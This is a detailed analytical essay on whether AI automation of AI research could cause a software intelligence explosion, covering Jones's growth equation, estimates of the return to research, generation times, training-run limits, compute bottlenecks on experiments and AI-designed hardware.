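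One supposed limit on attention has already been removed this way. In September 2026, *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* showed that even a rough approximation takes close to n² time in the worst case, assuming a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis. That stronger version was refuted a month later. Huang and Chen discuss a similar bound that depends on a different conjecture, about finding two perpendicular vectors in a large set, which the refutation leaves open.

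Results in mathematics are also easier to check than results in AI research. Claude checked its results on 3SUM and shortest paths with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, without running the algorithms on enormous inputs. No proof checker can confirm that a new architecture learns ten times as efficiently, so researchers have to test it by training models, which uses the same chips.

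## When the loop speeds up and when it fades

On today's chips, better software might raise effective compute by 5 orders of magnitude or by 13. How fast AI systems could achieve those gains depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement lets the chips run more AI researchers, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas and leaves harder ones to find.

### The condition for acceleration

Models of this process usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It explains how technology can improve at a steady rate while the number of researchers keeps growing. Ord and Cunningham and colleagues both apply it to AI:

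dA/dt = k × L^m × A^(1−b)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent m is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If m is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent. The exponent b is above zero and measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

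Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × L^m × A^(−b). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises. If b is 0.5, a hundredfold gain in efficiency cuts it to a tenth. Growth stays steady only if L^m rises as fast as A^b, so m times the growth rate of L must equal b times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort is then m/b. This ratio is the return to research, and it can be estimated from years in which humans did all the work.

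Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing, C. (In the earlier formulas for training, C stood for capability.) Research labour then grows in step with efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = k × C^m × A^(1+m−b)

and a growth rate of k × C^m × A^(m−b). Growth speeds up if m is greater than b, or in other words if the return to research is above 1. The table works through three cases. The last column assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a month.

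| m | b | Return to research | Growth rate after a tenfold gain | Total gain after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 26 per cent higher | 12 million-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Unchanged | 4,096-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 37 per cent lower | 170-fold |

In the top row, efficiency would become infinite after about 15 months, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. In the bottom row, the loop fades from the start, but it begins so fast that efficiency still rises 170-fold in a year.

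Papers on this subject use r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent on A, which is 1.1 in the top row. Other papers usually use it for the return to research, which is 1.2 in the same row. Both quantities have a threshold of 1, but their values can differ widely. When m is 0.6 and b is 0.2, the exponent is 1.4 and the return to research is 3.

The exponents may also change as software improves, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish acceleration at one moment from acceleration that lasts. A loop could pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it, and they say even that temporary acceleration would be notable.

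### Estimates of the return to research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask which side of the threshold AI is on. They illustrate the question with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress fades. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then 1.1 months, and even an endless series of them would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress fades only if the work needed for each doubling is more than twice that needed for the last.

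Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, mostly using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Field | Estimated return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning Atari-style games from less data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

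They rely most on computer vision, where the data are best and the field is close to current AI. The figure for algorithms in general is very rough. It is a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year divided by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

These figures mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they don't fully count gains in what models can do. Eth and Davidson think correcting each omission could as much as double the estimated return, and they put the current return at 1 to 4. For a fixed stock of chips, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, a range centred on the threshold, partly because researchers could no longer look for methods suited to ever larger machines and partly because computing power for experiments would stop growing. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently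 likely", and the estimates don't support a much stronger claim.

Better data haven't settled whether the return is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated it for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Their central estimate for language models is about 1.9, but they warn that the data on research effort and its results are very imperfect.

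The estimated return depends on the rate of software progress, which is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses growth in research staff at leading AI companies of about 2.36-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency rises 1.6-fold a year, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, the return is about 0.5. At the older standard estimate of threefold a year it is 1.3, and at Anson Ho's guess of tenfold it is 2.7. The loop would fade quickly at the lowest of these returns and accelerate strongly at the highest.

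Most of the estimates concern training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Tadepalli gives the most weight to the falling cost of inference at a fixed level of performance, combines it with three estimates for training, and estimates that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year. That makes the return 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

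### When AI can do only part of the research

The formula L = C × A assumes that AI can already do every part of AI research and that more copies can make up for less ability. Tadepalli objects that by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done. AI can do a growing share of them, but never quite all, and humans do the rest. Progress accelerates only if two conditions are met, and doing very well on one can't make up for failing the other. As before, efficiency has to rise fast enough to supply more AI labour. The share of tasks that only humans can do also has to shrink fast enough, or those tasks will hold up the rest however many AI researchers there are.

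To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete, which had doubled in length every 131 days since 2023. Better software accounts for a little under half of that growth. The mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, a rough guide to the mix in actual work, suggests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining work. This gives a return of 3.45 on capability, well above the threshold of 1.

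This second estimate is more speculative. It assumes that AI researchers' work has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, and that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. The latter may not be true of tasks like choosing a promising research direction.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random sets of inputs from the plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli doesn't treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on how wide the chosen ranges are. A more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. The pace of software efficiency gains therefore matters more than exactly how many research tasks AI can now do. The model leaves out experiments,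 however, so this may not hold if they slow the loop.

### Years of progress in one year

A return above 1 means that progress would accelerate, but it doesn't determine how much progress would happen before it stopped. Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a chance of about 20 per cent that it would produce more than ten. A "year of progress" is a year at the pace of 2020 to 2024, counting both better software and more computing. For comparison, GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT were three years apart.

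The simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. Software improves according to Jones's equation, except that research depends equally on labour and on computing for experiments. Because that computing doesn't grow, the exponent on labour, m, falls from 0.6 to 0.3. In the middle case b is 0.25, so the return is 1.2.

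That 1.2 comes from a series of adjustments to the estimate for computer vision.

| Adjustment | Reason | Return after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Doubled | Better training makes models more able as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Raised by 45 per cent | Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Cut by a quarter | Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Cut to nine-sixteenths | Researchers can't move on to larger machines | 1.7 |
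| Cut by 0.5 | The easiest gains will have gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden give reasons for each step, but most of the step sizes are judgements. Without the doubling, the same series ends at about 0.6, and progress slows down from the beginning. They also estimated a return of 1 to 2 by counting only reductions in the compute needed to run models, but that estimate leaves out the last three cuts. For the simulation, they let the return vary from 0.4 to 3.6.

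They also cap software improvement after full automation at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with the return falling steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. In the middle case, the return drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, after just under two orders of magnitude, and progress slows from then on. Since effective compute for training has lately grown about tenfold a year, each order of magnitude counts as one year of progress. If software has only five orders left, the loop cannot produce ten years of progress, however fast it runs.

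The remaining assumption is how much faster software improves on the day that AI takes over from the humans. AI labour is then 900 times what the humans supplied, but Davidson and Houlden expect only an eightfold speed-up, with a range from twofold to 32-fold. Answers from five AI researchers they cite imply about tenfold, and the equation gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

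This initial jump explains more of the result than the acceleration does. In the middle case, a tenfold gain in software raises the growth rate by only 12 per cent. The table compares the full simulation with a simpler calculation, in which software progress speeds up once, by the same range of factors, and then continues at that pace with no ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of normal progress, so software must improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year.

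| Progress | Chance in the full simulation | Chance with a constant speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Three years in one year | 57 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Ten years in one year | 18 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Three years in four months | 41 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Ten years in four months | 12 per cent | 0 |

Over a full year, the feedback barely changes the overall chances, because cases where progress accelerates roughly balance those where it slows down or hits the ceiling. It does matter for short bursts. The well-known 60 per cent figure therefore depends mainly on a guess about the initial jump, and someone who thinks that jump would be threefold should expect a much lower figure, even if the return to research is a little above 1.

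A version of the model in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years gives a 59 per cent chance of three years of progress in one year, and a 32 per cent chance of ten. This version starts earlier, when easy gains remain, so it assumes a higher return on research and a more distant ceiling. Davidson and Houlden call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They don't model how AI systems would make the improvements.

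### Progress in rounds

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, with each gain contributing to further gains immediately. In practice, AI systems have to find an improvement, build it into a model and start using that model before the improvement can help them find the next one. Ord calls the duration of this loop the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can be infinite.

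He numbers the rounds. The nth takes a time T_n and raises A by an amount ΔA_n. Any measure of ability that changes in this way reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

In words, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time, and their total gain has to grow without limit. The first condition is much harder to meet, because the total time can grow without limit even if each round is shorter than the last. This happens, for example, if the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. The second condition is easier because each gain can be smaller than the last, as long as the total still grows without limit.

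If every round takes at least some minimum time, however short, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite. A rule that makes A infinite in a finite time in the continuous version, such as a gain equal to the square of A, produces only very fast growth when rounds have a fixed length.

Ord illustrates the opposite case with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI systems take over the work of doubling the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The rounds add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. If no round could take less than three months, speed would eventually double every three months but remain finite.

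| Doublings completed | Total gain | Date with no minimum | Date with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 3 | 8-fold | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 4 | 16-fold | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 5 | 32-fold | Year 3.88 | Year 4 |
| 9 | 512-fold | Year 3.99 | Year 5 |
| 13 | 8,192-fold | Just before year 4 | Year 6 |

The two versions are identical for almost four years. After that, one goes to infinity and the other settles into four doublings a year, or 16-fold annual growth. Someone who saw only the first four rounds could not tell which version they were in.

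A minimum generation time prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time, but growth can still speed up if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. In Ord's example, A grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued for a year, A would rise about 310-fold, growing faster than exponentially throughout. Growth speeds up in this way when rounds have a fixed length and the return to research stays above 1, because each new model adds more research in the next round than is needed to offset the growing difficulty.

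Ord thinks it more plausible that each round would bring the same proportional gain. Growth would then start as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, the rounds would get shorter and growth would become faster than exponential. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off as software neared its ceiling. In the simplest equation for that last phase, growth is still at 90 per cent of its full rate when A is a tenth of the ceiling, and at 50 per cent when A is half of it. Since a tenth of the ceiling is only one order of magnitude below it, the slowdown could come late and with little warning.

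Ord's result barely weakens Davidson and Houlden's claims, because they never expected infinite growth and had already included a ceiling. It is a stronger objection to treating the date at which an equation reaches infinity as a forecast.

### Training runs that last for months

The generation time depends on what is being improved. In Ord's examples, it takes seconds to improve the program that gives a model instructions and lets it use tools, months to improve pretraining, and decades to develop a new way of printing chips. The shortest loops can't produce much improvement on their own, because an unchanging model that keeps rewriting the program around it will soon run out of useful changes.

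If every round needed a full training run of about three months, no round could be shorter than that. Eth and Davidson reply that developers choose how long to train and can use efficiency gains to finish sooner. In their example, a run takes two months, and better algorithms then make training 30 times as efficient. Developers could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If they could keep doing this, training time would approach zero.

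Efficiency gains can't shorten training runs indefinitely, because the supply of gains is limited. Five orders of magnitude would allow three of these 30-fold gains, which would cut a two-month run to about two days. Thirteen orders would allow eight, which would cut it to 13 minutes. The limit on software efficiency therefore sets a minimum training time by itself. Real runs would probably stop shrinking well before 13 minutes, since developers also have to prepare the data, fix failures and test the result. But cutting runs from two months to two days would already make the loop far faster, so the reply rebuts the claim that training runs prevent acceleration, though it doesn't show that growth could be infinite.

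In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how much this trade slows acceleration. In the middle of his range, software has to double about five times before it starts improving twice as fast. To halve the whole generation time, developers also need to halve the training run, which uses up one more doubling. The pace of improvement therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Training slows the fastest explosions most, proportionally. In an extreme scenario where one software doubling would have been enough to double the pace, it now takes two.

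The delay is much longer if AI research is automated suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. Davidson modeled that case in a simple spreadsheet, with software at first doubling about once a month. The spreadsheet calculates the time software would take to reach infinity, which is best read as the time until progress hits some other limit.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
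|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that if training runs still last about three months when AI takes over AI research, an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months. It could finish sooner mainly through improvements that need no retraining, such as running models with less compute or giving them better tools, but the spreadsheet leaves these out. Davidson calls his analysis a rough research note, and it assumes that developers can shorten a training run by dividing it among enough chips.

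When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the one-year probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points. Retraining slows acceleration, but it also softens a slowdown, because developers can return to longer training runs. The one-year results depended mostly on the initial jump anyway.

The minimum generation time still strongly affects what happens after that jump. Suppose Ord's exponential phase has begun and each round doubles software efficiency.

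| Minimum generation time | Growth per year | Time to gain 5 orders of magnitude | Time to gain 13 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 16-fold | 4 years | 11 years |
| One month | 4,096-fold | 17 months | 3.6 years |
| One week | More than 10¹⁵-fold | 4 months | 10 months |

With three-month rounds, growth would be only modestly faster than the recent tenfold yearly rise in effective compute, although all of it would come from software. With one-month rounds, each year would bring more than three years of progress at the recent rate. The bottom row is the least likely, because AI systems would have to find, train and test enough improvements for a doubling every week, on the same chips, while improvements kept getting harder to find.

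## Whether research can outrun the supply of experiments

AI systems that double their own software efficiency every month have to test ideas at the same pace, and each test uses chips. A company that adds thousands of AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips gets many more ideas but no more computing power to test them, and the new researchers soon spend most of their time waiting for results. Careful planning would reduce the number of wasted experiments, but only up to a point. On this argument, progress would speed up for a while and then, as ideas got harder to find, slow down until the company got more chips.

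### How much computing experiments use

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute 9.6 per cent of that, or about $500 million, to the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of such spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

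The OpenAI figure depends mostly on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the top of both ranges and the highest plausible rental price, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, and final runs would still be only about a quarter of total spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

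Companies buy a lot of computing when it is cheap compared with researchers, so heavy spending on experiments doesn't prove that research would stall without more of them. OpenAI's supply of computing hasn't been fixed either. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the company committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The objection, though, is about what happens if research labour grows much faster than the supply of chips.

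### How far thinking can replace chips

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The usual formula keeps σ the same however much of each input there is. With equal weights on chips and labour, it is

speed of progress = [½ × chips^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Suppose chips, labour and speed all start at 1, and only labour grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1 + 1/labour). Ten times the labour gives a speed of about 1.8, and no amount of labour raises it above 2. Speed has a ceiling at any elasticity below 1. The ceiling rises with the elasticity, and there is none at 1 or above.

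| Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | None |

The ceiling also depends on the weights in the formula. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget that about two-thirds of research spending went to computing and one-third to labour. If chips get a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to less than 8.

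Scarce chips can make self-improvement slow down even if they don't impose a ceiling on it. At an elasticity of 1, adding labour alone brings only labour's share of the benefit, so Ho and Whitfill divide all their estimates of the return to research by three. Their central estimate for language models falls from about 1.9 to 0.6, below the threshold for acceleration.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

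Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing per employee. A company that needs them in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. If companies always choose the cheapest mix, then

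ln(research computing ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing) + a constant.

For example, if computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company then uses a hundred times as much per employee, its elasticity is 2.

| Quantity | Where the figures came from | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | They include staff who do no research |
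| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job adverts, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Much of the pay data is estimated |
| Price of computing | Cloud rental prices for the chips each company probably used, per FLOP | The mix of chips is partly a guess |
| Training computing | Epoch AI's estimates for each company's notable models | Years without a major model repeat the previous figure |
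| Research computing | One-third of training computing, for every company and year | The ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024 |

The simplest version of the model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace computing. In the second version, research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

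The same facts can support both answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose wages stay the same, computing becomes ten times cheaper and the largest training run grows a hundredfold. A company responds by using a hundred times as much research computing per employee. Measured in raw computing, a tenfold change in relative prices led to a hundredfold change in the ratio of computing to employees, so the elasticity is 2. But an experiment at a hundredth of the size of the largest run now needs a hundred times the computing and costs ten times as much. The company runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, despite the higher price, so by this measure the elasticity is 0.

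Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Data or method | Elasticity, raw computing | Elasticity, frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in the price of labour | 2.77 | 0.13 |

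They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The 0.89 estimate is an exception, because an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling. The ceiling would be high, about 325 with equal weights, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of 1.

The second version has a more serious problem. It assumes that research computing is always a third of training computing, so the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run never changes. Only the number of staff can vary, so the estimate near zero mostly reflects changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that research and other non-final runs cost several times as much as final training, not a third as much. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect the elasticity, but nobody outside the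 companies knows whether the ratio was stable.

Neither version is clearly better. The first has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changes the answer, which shouldn't happen if the first version were correct. The study has only 27 data points, from a decade in which wages, training runs and computing budgets mostly rose together. It also treats all staff as equally able, so it can't show what smarter or faster researchers would achieve with the same chips.

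### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that the elasticity of substitution in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. Estimates for capital and labour in other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If they held for AI research, they would limit the speed-up to between 2-fold and 100-fold. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a limit of about 6-fold.

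Davidson points out that the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold in the data behind these estimates, but would change by several orders of magnitude in an intelligence explosion. He is right that nobody should trust the formula that far outside the data. This makes the estimates from other industries less informative, but it doesn't show that AI research has a higher elasticity.

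He also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Charles Jones has suggested that businesses eventually invent methods that make good use of whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could do this within days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because a new way of doing research needs testing too. A company that switched to much smaller experiments would still have to run some large ones to check that the small ones predicted their results.

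In an extreme example, Davidson imagines unlimited AI researchers replacing an experiment completely by working through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He doesn't expect this to be practical. On a fixed stock of chips, it would take more computation than running the experiment, because the AI researchers run on the same chips and would use far more arithmetic to imagine a multiplication than to do it.

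His most direct argument is that the ceilings are too low to believe. After talking to AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help, he finds a limit below tenfold implausible and doubts one below 30-fold. This is a judgement, and it is in slight tension with the simulation he ran with Houlden, in which 900 times the labour speeds up software progress only eightfold. If a shortage of experiments were the only reason for the speed-up being so small, the elasticity would be about 0.8 and the ceiling about 16. But duplicated work explains some of it, so the ceiling could be higher.

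Davidson adds that economists' estimates count the number of workers, not how clever or fast they are. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was sixfold. This is only a guess, but it suggests that better researchers could get much more from the same chips.

### Smaller experiments and better choices

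Davidson's best reply is that more efficient software lets a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. If inference improves as much, they can also run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling both inputs in the formula doubles the output at any elasticity, so the shortage of chips no longer matters, and whether the loop speeds up depends only on the return to research.

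Better software allows more experiments only if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful as the best models improve. If each experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, and a company keeps using all its chips for that run, then better software adds no experiments. Davidson replies that researchers could learn from smaller and smaller fractions. He also argues that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress didn't slow down.

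That history is good evidence that research does not strictly need frontier-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence about research with a fixed supply of chips, since researchers had more computing every year for experiments of other sizes. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson says a key question is whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. The record is mixed, since about half of the innovations on Barnett's list needed little computing to discover, but some methods help only at large scale.

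Davidson also replies that it is enough for one route to better AI to avoid expensive experiments. Better tools around a finished model might be such a route, as might better training data. But the gains from tools alone soon run out, and testing new data usually requires training a model.

The remaining option is to choose experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with 20 AI models and 24 human experts. The test used eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and at least two experts worked on each. Each participant could use one H100 for 40 hours. Participants designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote the code for everyone, so programming skill made little difference.

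Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, using computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If the recent trend applied to frontier research, better choices alone would make a fixed stock of chips twice as useful every three months.

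There are several reasons to expect less. The problems were small, and participants could quickly tell from a clear score whether an idea had worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems this could be chance. The quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months, much more slowly than their efficiency. The newer models came from companies whose computing power was growing rapidly, so the trend might not continue with a fixed supply of chips.

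The AI models mostly tuned or combined known methods. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the human experts' submissions did either. A budget of 40 hours on one chip may be too small to show whether AI systems can find the kind of idea that matters most.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace some of the experiments. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran. It used experimental computing 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. In the transcripts, the model often predicted an experiment's result before running it and decided in advance when to stop it. Thinking also uses chips, so with a fixed stock of them, extra thinking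 helps only if it saves more computing than it uses.

Overall, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the bottleneck at 10 to 40 per cent. He defined it as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware. At the older standard estimate of threefold a year, software gains about half an order of magnitude annually, so progress would have to average roughly ten times its normal speed. If labour and compute have equal weights, an elasticity of substitution below about 0.77 rules out that speed even with unlimited labour.

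He also says that the difference between an elasticity of 0.83 and one of 1 matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but the formula suggests that it matters sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is 10 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. With 100,000 times the labour, those figures rise to 20 and 316. The lower end of his range of probabilities is easier to defend than the upper end, because the outcome requires a high elasticity, a high enough return to research and enough room for software to improve.

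### Experiments on the experiment bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of existing data will not settle the dispute. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing whether methods developed in small training runs work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han have since tested the role of data, though only at small scale. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate the elasticity.

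AI agents are convenient subjects for such studies because an experimenter can run the same agent many times with different budgets. Early results suggested that agents couldn't make much use of extra computing. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a February test on real AI research problems, agents typically stopped improving after about nine hours. They spent much of the remaining budget on debugging, retries and near-repeats of earlier experiments.

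*MLS-Bench* (2026) came closer to testing Davidson's hope for smaller experiments. In the standard version of its language-model tasks, agents could do three full training runs. In another version, they could divide the computing for two of those runs among experiments of any size. Every agent except GPT-5.4 did worse in this version, out of five tested. GPT-5.4 used little of its computing budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and still did worse. Small experiments are useful only to researchers who can tell which results will hold in full training runs, which these agents mostly couldn't do.

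Later agents have done better with long runs. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, each using eight H200 chips for up to about eight days. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the results, where a lower score is better. Fable 5, the best model, reached 3,010 after a day and 2,726 by the end. The published percentages imply a starting score of about 3,290, so about half of Fable 5's improvement came after the first day. GPT-5.6 Luna had reached only 3,170 after a day on the same hardware, so the choice of model made a substantial difference.

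METR (2026) gave agents continuous access to several machines with H100s and asked them to improve a speedrun record. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, though METR thinks a better set-up would waste less. The agents were more cost-effective than people only on budgets of at most about $3,000, and fell behind on larger ones. Two older models appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. AI researchers that mistake noise for progress need more experiments, even if they have plenty of ideas.

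*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that among coding runs with the same agent and model, those that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. This doesn't show that more computing caused the higher scores, since an agent whose search is going well may keep searching.

Assigning budgets at random would remove that doubt. *RSIGym* (2026) provides an environment for AI research agents in which experimenters can change only the budget. To estimate the elasticity, they would also have to vary the amount of thinking separately from the computing used for experiments, as Jaffe and Sherburn did on a small scale. Even then, the result might not hold for the largest models. METR notes that some improvements to pretraining may take millions of dollars of computing to verify, so only a few companies can afford the decisive tests.

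## AI that designs chips and pays for more of them

A company that runs short of chips for experiments can use AI to help design better ones or earn the money to buy more. The new chips would still be digital silicon, so neither route needs a breakthrough in computing. But both are much slower than improving software, and the measured gains from AI-designed hardware are still small.

### From code to factories

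Besides the software intelligence explosion, Forethought describes two types that change the hardware too. In an AI-technology explosion, AI also takes over the research and design work of firms such as NVIDIA, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In a full-stack explosion, robots also build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

Each added loop takes longer to complete. The last column of the table shows the growth from each loop alone if every round doubled computing power or efficiency, assuming a round takes three months for software, a year for new chips and three years for new factories.

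| Type of explosion | Loop it adds | Forethought's chance that progress would accelerate | Growth per year from the added loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Better software | About 50 per cent | 16-fold |
| AI-technology | Better chips | About 75 per cent | 2-fold |
| Full-stack | More chips | About 90 per cent | 1.26-fold |

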